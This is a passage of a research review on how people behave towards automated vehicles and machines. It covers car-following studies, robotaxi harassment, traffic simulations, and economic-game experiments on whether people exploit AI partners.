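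This experiment tested first impressions, since participants saw each combination of car and manoeuvre only once, whereas Millard-Ball's argument is about people who have learned that automated cars stop. A pedestrian would have to see about 600 cars stop without a failure to be 95% confident that the chance of a car not stopping is below the earlier threshold of 0.5%. For the stricter threshold of one in 200,000, the pedestrian would have to see about 600,000.

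No experiment could give people that much experience, and few pedestrians will ever get it. They would have to rely on the cars' reputation, on other people's experience, or on seeing the car slow down before they cross. Many people probably become confident long before they have enough experience to justify it. An experiment that followed the same pedestrians over several weeks could show how quickly this happens, especially if it compared a car that always stopped with one that sometimes kept its right of way.

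Mistrust can make people more cautious around automated cars. In *Cyclists' intentions to yield for automated cars at intersections*, Vlakveld, van der Kint and Hagenzieker (2020) showed participants animations in which they were cycling towards a junction and had the right of way. Participants who had first watched a negative video about automated cars yielded to them more often than those who had watched a positive one. The less they trusted the cars' abilities, the more inclined they were to slow down. Some of these cyclists were therefore giving up their legal priority. If growing trust leads cyclists to use that priority, researchers might record bolder behaviour towards automated cars even though nobody is exploiting them.

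### Vandals, testers and children

Some people go out of their way to obstruct or damage robots even though it saves them no time. Moore and colleagues (2020), in *Defense Against the Dark Cars*, call this "griefing", a term from online gaming for deliberately harassing other players. They saw examples during road studies with cars that looked driverless but had a hidden driver. They note that people's reactions to automated vehicles range from curiosity to vandalism.

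Press reports include more serious cases. Liu cites a 2018 Arizona Central story about attacks on Waymo's vans that included a slashed tyre and a pointed gun. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco disabled robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. This exploited the cars' caution, since a human driver would have got out and removed the cone. But the protesters objected to robotaxis in the city and were not trying to get anywhere faster.

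Children can be just as persistent with robots. In a 2015 study, Dražen Brščić and colleagues observed children around a robot in a Japanese shopping mall. Some repeatedly blocked its way, and a few insulted, kicked or punched it. The researchers modeled when abuse was likely and used the model to help the robot move away in time, which reduced the abuse. The children weren't trying to get anywhere faster, and curiosity or the fun of getting a reaction seems a better explanation than opportunism or hatred of robots.

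Among adult drivers, anger probably plays a part. In another study that Liu describes, 622 people imagined annoying driving and reported more anger when an automated car was responsible than when a person did the same thing. In the car-following part of Ma and Zhang's experiment, aggressive and moderate drivers were more likely to want to overtake, honk or do something else when the car ahead was automated. However, the automated cars in those scenes also waited longer than the human-driven ones, so the drivers may have been reacting to the delay.

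One way to tell hostility from opportunism is to ask whether the person would act the same way if it saved no time. An opportunistic driver who takes a robotaxi's turn at a narrow gap would have no reason to do so if the road were wide enough for both. Surveys that count both hostility and opportunism as bullying can't show which is more common, and the two call for different responses. A robotaxi that doesn't give way stops the opportunist from saving time, but it might make the encounter more enjoyable for someone who wants a reaction.

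## Do people who drive among automated vehicles adopt their habits?

If cautious automated vehicles set safer norms, people who often drive behind them should adopt some of their habits, such as keeping to the speed limit, leaving more room and braking less sharply, and should keep them after the automated vehicle has turned off. Researchers have mostly looked for such changes in car-following, which is how drivers adjust their speed and distance to the vehicle ahead. Their results conflict, and most describe how people drove while they were still behind an automated vehicle, not afterwards.

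### Behind an automated car

Besides headway, these studies often measure time to collision, the time left before a crash if neither car changes speed. It equals the gap to the car ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing.

*Integration of automated vehicles in mixed traffic* (Mahdinia, Mohammadnazar and colleagues, 2021) analysed a field experiment by Texas A&M University. *Sharing the Road* (Huang, Wen and colleagues) reports that people's speed and acceleration fluctuated less behind an automated car than behind a human-driven one, and that their times to collision were longer. The car in front was always travelling below 40 km/h.

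*Influence of Autonomous Vehicles on Car-Following Behavior of Human Drivers* (Rahmati and colleagues, 2019) studied people driving the last vehicle in a line of three. The first vehicle replayed speeds recorded in real traffic on an American highway, and the second was either Texas A&M's automated Chevy Bolt or a car with a human driver. Alhuraish and colleagues report that drivers in this study followed the automated car more closely and at more variable speeds. They also report that Wen and colleagues found shorter headways behind Waymo's cars in the company's public recordings.

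In another field test, published in 2020, Zhao and colleagues kept the lead car below 60 km/h. Huang and colleagues report that the effect of an automated lead car depended on how much the driver behind it trusted automated vehicles.

Huang and colleagues' own study also used Waymo's recordings. Among stretches of highway driving in which one vehicle followed another for more than 15 seconds, they found 229 cases of a person following a Waymo and 1,246 of a person following another human driver. People kept a shorter headway behind a Waymo than behind a human driver when the leader was travelling below 45 km/h, and a longer one when it was travelling above 85 km/h. Between those speeds there was no significant difference. At 30 km/h, the fitted model gives a headway of about 1.6 seconds behind a Waymo and 1.8 behind a human driver. At 100 km/h, it gives about 2.0 seconds behind a Waymo and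 1.8 behind a human driver.

People also left about 0.8 metres more room to the side when they passed a Waymo than when they passed a human-driven car. That suggests some wariness, though the finding is based on only 63 passes.

### Why the results conflict

The longer times to collision that Mahdinia and colleagues found are compatible with the shorter headways that Rahmati and colleagues found, because time to collision also depends on how fast the gap is closing. A driver 15 metres behind another car and closing at 3 metres a second has 5 seconds to collision, while a driver 10 metres behind and closing at 1 metre a second has 10. People behind a smooth, predictable car could follow it more closely but match its speed better, which would produce both results.

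This doesn't explain why people drove more steadily in one of the Texas A&M studies and less steadily in the other. Huang and colleagues don't explain it either, because their summary contradicts their results. In the summary, they report that people's speeds varied more behind a Waymo at high speed, but in the results, they report that speeds varied less when the car ahead was going faster than 43 km/h.

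Speed explains part of the disagreement about distance. Waymo's recordings include both slow and fast traffic, so a study that pools them could find shorter headways, longer ones or no difference, depending on the mix of speeds. But speed does not explain the disagreement about time to collision. Mahdinia and colleagues found longer times in tests below 40 km/h, while Huang and colleagues found longer times only below 15 km/h and shorter times above 38 km/h. Huang and colleagues suggest that public roads are more complicated than test sites.

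If trust matters as much as Zhao and colleagues' test suggests, a study's result can depend on who takes part. Suppose half of a group trusts automated cars and follows them 0.2 seconds more closely, while the other half distrusts them and follows 0.2 seconds further back. The average would show no effect, even though every driver had changed. A study that recruited mostly drivers who trust automated cars would find closer following.

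Automated vehicles also differ in how steadily they drive. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, had 25 people drive in a line and found that small changes in speed died out along it. When they simulated a line of cars with commercial adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, similar changes grew into stop-and-go waves. Cruise control is much simpler than the software in a robotaxi, but the result shows that an automated car does not necessarily drive steadily. A person following a car that keeps slowing down and speeding up will do the same without having adopted any habit.

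In *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles*, Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2026) used a driving simulator to vary separately whether the car ahead looked automated or ordinary and whether it drove like an automated vehicle or like a person. They fitted standard car-following models to the participants' driving. People kept shorter headways behind automated vehicles and left smaller gaps when traffic stopped.

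Most of these results point to closer following at town speeds. This is hard to call imitation, because Waymo's cars keep longer following distances than human drivers do, and someone who copied them would leave more room. People who close up on a robotaxi probably do so because they expect it to drive predictably. This behavioural adaptation is closer to the carelessness that the moral hazard argument predicts than to the safer habits that Moran hopes for.

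The evidence from Waymo's recordings is weaker than the number of cases suggests. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* that Waymo smooths the recorded movements, using later frames to correct earlier ones. This removes some of the abrupt braking and delayed starts that car-following researchers try to measure. They compared the recordings with film of robotaxis in Phoenix and found that Waymo's data underrepresent short headways and sudden braking. Each recording also lasts only 20 seconds, which is too short to show a driver getting used to automated vehicles.

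### Copying good and bad habits

A simulator study from SWOV, a Dutch road safety institute, gives better evidence that people copy automated vehicles. In *Driver behavioural adaptations to simulated automated vehicles, potential implications for traffic microsimulation* (De Zwart, Kamphuis and Cleij, 2023), people drove the same route three times, each time with a different share of automated vehicles in the traffic. The simulated automated vehicles kept more strictly to their speed, reacted faster and followed the car ahead more closely than the simulated human drivers did.

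In a study by De Zwart and colleagues, participants' speeds varied less and came closer to the limit as the share of automated vehicles rose. Participants also reacted faster and pulled away more quickly at traffic lights, but they followed other vehicles more closely in both time and distance. The researchers call this "social contagion". At 50 km/h, a driver whose headway falls from 2 seconds to 1.5 has 7 metres less room to brake. Slower driving would make up for some of that, but nothing in the result suggests that people chose which habits to copy based on safety.

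Pacing could explain the change in speed, because participants were more likely to get stuck behind an automated vehicle when more were on the road. To rule this out, researchers would have to look at participants' speeds when the road ahead was clear.

The closer following is harder to explain this way, because anyone can hang back from the car in front, but practice may be a cause. In the automated-truck experiment by Chen and colleagues, each person drove four times, and the average headway shrank by 0.13 seconds with each successive drive, or about a quarter of a second by the third. Chen and colleagues randomised the order of the drives and allowed for practice in their analysis. Any study that sends people round the same route repeatedly needs to do something similar.

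A 2014 simulator experiment by Gouy and colleagues also points to imitation. People drove next to platoons, which are lines of automated vehicles travelling close together. According to Chen and colleagues, the participants began following the vehicle ahead of them more closely. They were driving beside the platoons, not behind them, so neither pacing nor trust in the vehicle ahead explains the change. Chen and colleagues cite other simulator work in which people also followed more closely next to lanes reserved for automated vehicles.

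Where drivers are relative to an automated vehicle may affect which of its habits they can copy. Drivers in the next lane can easily see how much room it leaves ahead. Those directly behind can easily tell its speed, but the vehicle blocks their view of most of the gap. People behind a robotaxi might therefore learn to drive at its speed without learning to keep its distance. This is a guess, but an experiment could test it by having the same people drive behind and beside cars that leave long gaps.

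If people copy the automated vehicles around them, the effect on human driving depends on how developers program those vehicles. Operators could be tempted to shorten following distances, because this fits more vehicles on the road and discourages other drivers from cutting in. An automated vehicle may be able to follow closely and safely because it reacts quickly, but a person who copies the short gap reacts more slowly and may not be safe.

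### Safer averages without safer drivers

Traffic can become safer on average even if nobody changes how they drive. Suppose human drivers keep an average headway of 1.8 seconds and robotaxis keep 2.5. If robotaxis go from 0% to 10% of traffic, the average rises to 1.87 seconds only because the mix of vehicles has changed. Adaptation would mean that the same people drive differently.

The mix of traffic can also affect figures that cover only human drivers, because people follow different kinds of vehicle differently. The experiment by Chen and colleagues separated this effect from changes in how people drive. The 63 participants, mostly young university students, drove on a simulated motorway in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the other traffic was automated trucks. As the share of trucks rose, participants spent less of their following time within 1.5 seconds of the vehicle ahead. The averages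 for the lowest and highest shares show where this change came from.

| | 20% trucks | 80% trucks |
|---|---|---|
| **Following time spent behind a truck** | 7.8% | 47.6% |
| **Short headways when behind a truck** | 16.0% | 11.7% |
| **Short headways when behind a car** | 29.4% | 24.6% |
| **Short headways overall** | 28.5% | 18.1% |

People were much less likely to follow closely when the vehicle ahead was a truck, and at the higher share of trucks in traffic, they spent six times as much of their following time behind one. Their headways behind each kind of vehicle did not change significantly. Once the researchers allowed for the time spent behind trucks, the share of trucks in traffic no longer had a significant effect. They conclude that the change in the mix of vehicles people followed explains the whole improvement.

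The averages support a weaker conclusion. If people had followed each kind of vehicle at 80% exactly as they did at 20%, the new mix of leaders would have given an overall figure of about

0.476 × 16.0% + 0.524 × 29.4% = 23.0%

That accounts for roughly half of the fall from 28.5% to 18.1%. The other half comes from lower figures behind both trucks and cars at the higher share. Those differences are small enough to be chance, so the experiment does not show that anyone adapted. It doesn't rule out some adaptation either, because a modest change would be hard to detect with 63 people who differed a lot from one another.

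Chen and colleagues offer two reasons why they did not find the clear adaptation that Gouy and colleagues found. Their trucks travelled in platoons of two or three with fairly long gaps, so drivers had no close following to copy. The researchers also measured driving over whole trips, while an effect might be strongest just after a driver has been alongside a platoon.

The longer headways did not reduce near-crashes. Participants came within 1.5 seconds of hitting the vehicle ahead about four times per 100 kilometres, whatever the share of trucks. These near-crashes mostly happened when someone closed in quickly on a slower vehicle near a slip road, and keeping a longer headway the rest of the time did little to prevent them.

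It is also unclear whether real traffic would show the same improvement. All the trucks in the experiment were automated, so people may have kept back because the trucks were 15 metres long. Studies of real roads have found that drivers follow light trucks and vans more closely than cars. If people did the same with automated trucks, adding more of these trucks would shorten the average headway, again without anyone changing how they drive.

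A city could be misled if it used average headways and speeds to judge whether robotaxis had changed local driving habits. Those averages would shift as robotaxis joined the traffic and more people ended up behind them, even if nobody's habits had changed. To find adaptation, analysts would have to exclude the robotaxis and compare people following the same kind of vehicle, ideally one driven by a human.

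### What traffic simulations assume about people

Simulations can test shares of automated vehicles that no city has reached, but researchers have to specify how the simulated people drive. In three recent examples, they fixed this behavior in advance and did not let the drivers learn.

Borsos and colleagues used Vissim, a commercial traffic simulator, to model the street in Győr where automated vehicles made other cars slow down outside the kindergarten. They ran 220 combinations of traffic volume and share of automated vehicles, for 1,100 simulated hours in total. With fewer than 1,200 vehicles an hour, a larger share of automated vehicles lowered average speeds along the whole street, but in heavier traffic it raised them slightly.

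The simulated people's preferred speeds came from the 80 cars that the researchers had filmed and stayed the same whatever the share of automated vehicles. A driver who wanted to do 42 km/h still wanted to do 42 when almost all the other cars were doing 30. As in Searson and colleagues' simulation, automated vehicles could slow people down but could not change their habits.

In *Modeling Autonomous Vehicle-Targeted Aggressive Merging Behaviors in Mixed Traffic Environment*, Bae, Hunter and colleagues (2023) assumed a much less friendly response. They simulated a motorway exit in the open-source simulator SUMO. Ordinary drivers joined the exit lane where it began. Aggressive drivers stayed in the faster adjacent lane as long as they could, then forced their way in front of an automated vehicle, even when there was almost no gap, relying on it to brake. When no automated vehicle was within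 reach, they merged normally.

Over 500 runs, the researchers varied the share of automated vehicles from 10% to 50% of traffic and the share of aggressive drivers among the rest from none to all. In heavy traffic, when cars were queuing for the exit, the aggressive drivers got through significantly faster. The average travel time for all vehicles hardly changed, so the other vehicles lost about as much time as the aggressive drivers saved. Human drivers who weren't targeted also lost time, because some were stuck behind automated vehicles that had to brake. Sometimes several aggressive drivers targeted the same automated vehicle and brought its lane to a standstill. In light traffic there was no queue to jump, and the aggressive drivers saved no significant time.

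This is a useful estimate of the harm exploitation could do, but it is not evidence that people would behave this way. Bae and colleagues had no field data to test their assumption, and they deliberately modelled an extreme. Their aggressive drivers merged bumper to bumper, much closer than in most of the recorded cut-ins in front of Waymo's cars. They also fixed the number of aggressive drivers from the start, whereas a real commuter who lost time to queue-jumpers every morning might start jumping the queue too. If enough people did so, there would be fewer patient drivers left to overtake, and queue-jumping would save less time.

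In *Agent-Agnostic Centralized Training for Decentralized Multi-Agent Cooperative Driving*, Yan, König and Burgard (2024) simulated a motorway slip road in SUMO. They set the automated vehicles to change lanes timidly, accepting only large gaps, ignoring chances to gain speed, and braking and accelerating gently. The simulated human drivers kept SUMO's default settings.

In the simulation, automated vehicles queued on the slip road for a chance to merge even when they made up only 5% of traffic. Human drivers went round them and merged by making motorway traffic slow down. As the share of automated vehicles rose, the queue grew until it blocked the merging lane for everyone. At 80%, only about 30% of the vehicles arriving on the slip road got through before the simulation ended.

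The simulated human drivers got ahead of the automated vehicles, though they weren't programmed to target them. They were bolder by default and would have gone around any car that hesitated as long, so this is not exploitation in the strict sense. Some drivers on real roads may push in ahead of automated vehicles for the same reason.

Yan and colleagues then trained the automated vehicles to cooperate. Those on the motorway learned to slow down or change lanes to let others in, though journeys took slightly longer. When 80% of vehicles were automated, three times as many vehicles got through from the slip road as before. But the simulated people did not learn that automated vehicles would now make room, so the model can't show whether people would take advantage of this or start making room for others themselves.

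### Letting simulated drivers learn

None of these models can show a norm changing, because the simulated drivers would go straight back to their old driving if the automated vehicles were removed.

Adding one rule lets the drivers learn. Suppose that after each trip, a driver's preferred speed moves 5% of the way towards the average speed of the other traffic. Half of that traffic is automated and does 30 km/h, and the other half is people who prefer 42 km/h and have a clear enough road to drive at that speed. The average is 36 km/h, which is 6 km/h below what each person prefers, so each person's preferred speed falls by 0.3 km/h after the first trip. It reaches 36 km/h after about 27 trips. If the automated vehicles disappear at that point, people keep driving at 36 km/h because everyone around them now does the same.

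This model produces a new habit only because it assumes that people copy one another. If it assumed instead that each slow trip made people impatient, the same traffic would make them drive faster. De Zwart and colleagues argue that simulations should include social contagion, but researchers first need to measure how quickly people's preferences change, in which direction, and whether the change lasts.

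Such figures could also come from existing experiments. *Driving simulator dataset on human driven vehicles' speed compliance* (Reddy and Farah, 2025) contains data on 36 people who drove on a motorway where the limit dropped from 100 km/h to 70 and then 50. Connected automated vehicles made up 0%, 10% or 40% of the traffic and received each new limit 300, 600 or 900 metres in advance. If people slowed down earlier when more of these vehicles were around, even with no vehicle close ahead, that would suggest imitation.

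### Why forecasts for mixed traffic disagree

Predictions about mixed traffic also differ because researchers model different automated vehicles. In *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026) used more than 10 million four-second segments of recorded driving to fit a car-following model separately for each of the four combinations of human or automated follower and human or automated leader. They then simulated different mixtures of the four at different speeds.

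The number of vehicles that can pass a point in an hour is 3,600 divided by the average headway in seconds, where headway includes the vehicle's length. An average of 2 seconds gives 1,800 vehicles an hour, and 2.5 seconds gives 1,440. At 36 km/h, the automated vehicles kept longer headways than people did, so adding more of them reduced the flow. At 72 and 108 km/h, they kept shorter headways, so adding more of them increased it. Two studies with the same share of automated vehicles could therefore reach opposite conclusions if they tested different speeds.

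Lyu and colleagues note that the studies with the most optimistic results often assume vehicles that communicate and follow one another closely. Studies of cars already on sale have more often found cautious headways, slow reactions and disturbances that grow from one car to the next. An apparent effect of speed may also partly reflect the type of road, because recordings of fast automated driving come mostly from highways and recordings of slow automated driving from other places. The same problem could affect the reversal Huang and colleagues found in people's headways behind Waymos, although they used only highway recordings, where slow driving usually means congestion.

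This approach is more realistic than giving every simulated person the same fixed settings, because it lets people drive differently behind an automated vehicle. The fitted model tended to give people smaller minimum gaps behind automated vehicles, which matches the simulator results of Reddy and colleagues. But the simulation assigns each driver's settings at the start and keeps them for the whole run. Like the other models, it can't show a driver carrying a habit from one trip to the next.

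### Looking for change in robotaxi cities

None of the road studies described here compares human driving on the same streets before and after robotaxis arrived. Zhang and colleagues used recordings from different years, but their aim was to check the quality of Waymo's data rather than to detect a change in habits. Waymo made its recordings in several American cities before 2021, and the researchers filmed robotaxis from a helicopter in Phoenix and nearby Chandler in January 2023.

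One of their comparisons covered queues moving off at a green light. People behind a robotaxi left similar headways in the two sets of data, but the Phoenix film included no more than ten such cases, too few to detect anything but a large change. The robotaxis had apparently changed more. In Phoenix they moved off about 2 seconds after the car ahead, sooner than any robotaxi in the older recordings. A study that follows a city for several years would have to record how the robotaxis drove each year, since people can't copy cautious driving that the software no longer produces.

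Comparisons with older data can also mislead. Human drivers moved off more slowly in Waymo's recordings than at three American intersections that traffic cameras filmed for a 2005 study. The second car in the queue crossed 2.9 seconds after the first in Waymo's recordings, compared with 2.3 seconds in the 2005 study. Zhang and colleagues think the recordings probably exaggerate the delay, so the difference may not mean that people drive more calmly around Waymos.

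Sample size would not be the main obstacle to a proper before-and-after study. Human drivers' speeds on San Francisco's 25 mph streets have a standard deviation of about 5.5 mph, so measuring about 12,000 independent cars in each period would give an 80% chance of detecting a change as small as 0.2 mph, the size of the spillover in Springfield. A busy street carries that many cars in a day or two.

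It would be harder to show that robotaxis had caused the change. Researchers would need to exclude drivers whom a robotaxi was holding up, and compare the results with measurements from similar streets without robotaxis over the same period. Waymo's sensors could record traffic on a street only after the company's cars arrived, so a city would need to have had its own detectors running before then.

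## Do people exploit a machine more readily than a person?

Traffic recordings can show that drivers leave less room in front of a robotaxi, but not whether they would do the same to a person who drove the same way. Laboratory games can test this, because researchers can keep the partner's behaviour the same and change only whether people believe the partner is a person or a machine.

In a typical experiment, participants play a game for small sums of money with a partner they can't see. Some learn that the partner is a person, and others that it is a computer program. If the program cooperates as often as people do in the same game, any difference in how participants treat it must come from their beliefs about machines.

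People might cooperate less with a machine than with a person for several reasons. They might expect the machine to be selfish and defect to protect themselves. They might expect it to cooperate but feel less guilty about taking advantage of it. Or they might think it won't retaliate if they defect. These explanations predict different results in games like the prisoner's dilemma.

| | Partner has already cooperated, no later meeting | Both choose at once, no later meeting | Same partners meet repeatedly |
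|---|---|---|---|
| **Distrust** | No difference | Less cooperation with the machine | Less cooperation with the machine |
| **Less guilt** | Less cooperation with the machine | Less cooperation with the machine | Less cooperation with the machine |
| **Expected impunity** | No difference | No difference | Less cooperation with the machine |

### When the partner has already cooperated

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine online experiments with 1,975 people in the United States. Each person played one game once, for a bonus of up to $2. The researchers set the AI to cooperate as often as people had in the same position, and truthfully told participants whether they were playing with a person or an AI.

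In the Trust game, the first player can stop, which gives each player 60 cents, or hand the decision to the second player, who chooses between $1.40 each and taking $2 while the first player gets nothing. The second player knows that the first has cooperated and that they won't meet again, so neither distrust nor fear of retaliation should matter. A driver who can see that the robotaxi has already stopped is in much the same position. In the game, 75% of second players chose the equal split when the first player was a person, but only 34% did when it was an AI.

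| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust, first player** | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| **Trust, second player** | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| **Chicken** | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| **Stag Hunt** | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

In every game, participants expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from people, which is strong evidence that they didn't distrust it. First players in the Trust game were just as willing to take a risk on an AI as on a person.

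In the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, where both players chose at the same time, the gap was only 13 percentage points. Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, which make it easier to find a difference in the predicted direction. With ordinary two-sided tests, both gaps would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold for significance. The gap in the Trust game is far too large to be due to chance.

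The chicken game most resembles meeting at a narrow gap in the road, but its result is the least certain. When the researchers later had 214 more people play it against an AI, more of them gave way than before. The researchers attribute this partly to people exploiting the AI less and partly to people being more cautious during the Covid-19 pandemic. The result for the Trust game held up with 422 more people.

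The penalty for a clash was also small in the laboratory version of chicken. If neither player gave way, both got nothing, only 40 cents less than a player got for backing down. With these payoffs, a player who cared only about money should have gone first whenever the chance that the partner would also go was below 60%. In the earlier narrow-gap example, that chance had to be below 0.5%. The experiment therefore can't show how people behave when a wrong guess means a crash.

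Some people might exploit a machine because they enjoy beating it. Stag Hunt tests this, because a player who defects against a cooperative partner gets $1 instead of $2 but leaves the partner with nothing. Someone who mainly wanted to beat their partner would give up the extra dollar. Few people did. Cooperation was 80% with the AI and 86% with people, and the difference was not significant. So most people who exploited the AI in the other games probably did it for the money.

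In the last experiment, the researchers made the partner's kindness harder to dismiss. The partner, who moved second, could pass the final decision back to the first player, which was risky and could not earn the partner more than stopping would. The first player then chose between $1 each and taking $2 while the partner got nothing. Of the first players who reached this choice, 43% shared with a person and 22% with an AI. Those who took everything reported feeling significantly less guilty when the partner was an AI.

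### Guilt in the United States and Japan

Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated the Trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared the results with those of the earlier American participants. In the Trust game, 56% of Japanese second players shared with an AI and 66% with a person. In the prisoner's dilemma, Japanese cooperation rates were 41% with people and 42% with AI.

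After the game, participants rated how guilty they felt on a scale from 0 to 6. Those who had exploited an AI averaged 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. Americans who had exploited a person averaged 1.5, while Japanese participants felt about equally guilty whether they had exploited a person or an AI.

The American ratings probably understate how much less guilt people feel about exploiting a machine than a person. They cover only people who exploited their partner, and those who would have felt worst about it had presumably shared. Few second players in the Trust game exploited a person, so those who did were probably less prone to guilt than average. Most exploited the AI, so that group was closer to average.

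Karpus and colleagues' data can't establish their claim that the exploitation of machines is absent in Japan. Among Japanese participants who could exploit a cooperative partner, or expected to be able to, 69% cooperated with a person and 61% with an AI in the two games combined. The difference was not significant, but the researchers calculated that the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The evidence that people in Japan exploit machines less than Americans do is stronger, though it comes mainly from the Trust game.

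The link with guilt is also only a correlation. The researchers suggest that Japanese participants may care more about their reputation even with a machine, or may be more likely to imagine a person who benefits from what the machine earns. Guilt could accompany either without being the reason people cooperate.

The researchers illustrate the prisoner's dilemma with a road that a broken-down truck has narrowed. Two cars can still pass each other if both slow down, unlike at the gap in the earlier example. A driver who expects the other to slow down can push through, but if both try this, both have to stop. If the laboratory results carry over to traffic like this, they expect robotaxis to catch on in Tokyo before New York.

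### Similar cooperation for different reasons

Cooperation rates alone can hide exploitation. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) had 402 people play the prisoner's dilemma with partners labelled as human or AI and predict what each partner would do. Participants cooperated with people 50.7% of the time and with AI 47.8% of the time, not a significant difference. But their predictions show that they defected against people and AI for different reasons.

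| | With a person | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperated** | 50.7% | 47.8% |
| **Defected, expecting the partner to defect** | 34.6% | 30.7% |
| **Defected, expecting the partner to cooperate** | 14.7% | 21.5% |

People were somewhat more likely to exploit an AI than a person, but slightly less likely to defect against it out of distrust, so the two effects partly cancelled out. Men cooperated less with AI than with people (42.7% compared with 47.9%), mainly because they exploited it more, while women treated both about the same.

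People may not report these predictions entirely honestly. Someone who has just cheated a person might excuse it by saying they expected to be cheated, but not bother with an excuse after cheating a machine. That would make distrust of people look more common than it is, though needing an excuse only for cheating a person would itself be a sign of guilt.

Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, reviewed 162 studies in which people dealt with a human or with a machine that performed equally well. People were less generous to machines, for example sharing less in dictator games, in which one player decides how much money to give the other. They also behaved less morally towards machines and felt less guilt. But they relied on machines about as much as on people when doing so was risky. This pattern fits the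 guilt explanation better than the distrust one.

However, Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference in strategic choices in economic games, where each player's result depends on what the other does. This is hard to reconcile with the large gap Karpus and colleagues found among Americans. An average over many kinds of games could miss exploitation that occurs in only some of them, and similar choices can have different motives, as in Bazazi and colleagues' experiment. The American results may also be unusually large.

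### When the same partners meet again

A driver who meets robotaxis every day is in a repeated game, where behaviour can depend on what people can get away with as well as on guilt. Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2021) at Jaume I University in Castellón, Spain, studied repeated games of a known length in *The "Human Factor" in Prisoner's Dilemma Cooperation*. They trained an AI on people's choices in earlier sessions so that it would play as those people had. Participants began with similar expectations of the AI and of human partners, but they cooperated 60–80% of the time with people and 20–40% of the time with the AI. The researchers attribute this to a lack of empathy with the machine rather than fear of it.

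In *Exploiting the machine*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) used an artificial agent that behaved as a human would and acted on behalf of a real person. In one-shot games, participants were as likely to cooperate with the agent as with people. In repeated games, they were less likely to cooperate with the agent than with people, and they more often defected while expecting it to cooperate.

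We would expect a gap only in repeated games if people thought they could get away with exploiting a machine. Participants may have seen the agent as a program that played the odds and so was unlikely to retaliate. If so, they were responding to how they thought it would play as well as to the fact that it was a machine. But guilt could produce the same gap if people build up goodwill over several rounds with a human partner but not with a machine.

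### A machine that talks and retaliates

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) tested a machine that does retaliate. They had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a language model from late 2025. Each person played seven games, and after every round the game had an 80% chance of continuing. Defecting against a cooperative partner earned 7 points more than cooperating. If the partner responded by defecting for the rest of the game, the player lost 13 points in each later round. On average four more rounds followed, so a player who defected against such a partner could expect to gain 7 points and lose 52.

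One group of participants played GPT-5.2 and couldn't talk to it. A second group could chat with it before each game, and a third before every round. A fourth group chatted with another participant before every round.

| Partner and chat | Rounds in which both players cooperated |
|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2, no chat** | 45% |
| **GPT-5.2, chat before each game** | 81% |
| **GPT-5.2, chat before every round** | 83% |
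| **Person, chat before every round** | 69% |

A single chat before each game raised cooperation almost as much as a chat before every round. The human participants cooperated in 49% of rounds without chat, 84% with a chat before each game and 85% with a chat before every round. Without chat, GPT-5.2 almost always began by cooperating, and when cooperation broke down, the human had nearly always defected first. GPT-5.2 then usually punished the defection, often until the end of the game. Cooperation rose in later games, perhaps because people had learned that the machine both cooperated and retaliated.

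People who could chat cooperated at least as much with GPT-5.2 as with a person. Their cooperation rate was about 8 percentage points higher with the machine, but this difference was only borderline significant and faded in the last three games.

Third, people seemed to use different strategies with humans and with GPT-5.2. The most common strategy with a human partner was tit for tat (40%), while with GPT-5.2 it was unconditional cooperation (also 40%). This result is tentative because fewer than one in six rounds in the games with GPT-5.2 and chat came after a defection, and someone who never faces a defection will look unconditionally cooperative even if they would have retaliated.

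Fourth, people discussed payoffs and credibility more with GPT-5.2 than with other people, whose messages were typically two words long. Anwar and Georgalos also report that players kept 94–98% of their promises to cooperate if the partner did, but carried out only half of their threats to punish. The threat figure seems to describe mostly GPT-5.2's behavior. It combines messages from both sides, and in the games with chat before every round, people made only about 14 threats. The researchers could check 108 threats, so about 94 or more must have come from GPT-5.2.

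This experiment doesn't isolate beliefs about the partner as the Karpus experiments do. GPT-5.2 was more cooperative than the human partners, and people had 120 seconds to chat with it but only 40 with each other. The group that chatted with GPT-5.2 was at Lancaster and the other two groups were at Birmingham, so differences between the students could also affect the comparisons between chat and no chat and between machine and person.

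No group played against people without chat, either, so we can't tell whether 49% is low by human standards. The experiment shows that people don't always take advantage of a cooperative machine, but it doesn't show that talking to the machine removes a tendency to do so. There may be other ways to win cooperation. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) found that people cooperated with fair agents about as much as with other people, and *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) argues that in mixed groups an agent's behaviour matters more than whether it is human.

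The machine's statements to people may be the most useful part of the experiment for robotaxis. GPT-5.2's descriptions of its strategy almost always included returning cooperation and responding to defection. A robotaxi has only a second or two to settle who goes first, so drivers would have to know its policy in advance.

### Empty and occupied cars

In many of these experiments, the machine had no use for the money, so exploiting it harmed no one and low guilt seems reasonable. But a robotaxi often has a passenger on board, so exploiting it can harm a person.

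People treat machines better when a person benefits from what the machine earns. *Social Preferences Towards Humans And Machines* compared different ways of handling a machine's earnings in an experiment with 1,198 people. Participants were substantially more generous, and returned kindness more, when they knew that a person would receive the money. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project*, which describes the same research, reports that people in the dictator game were almost twice as willing to share when told a person would benefit as when told nothing about where the money went.

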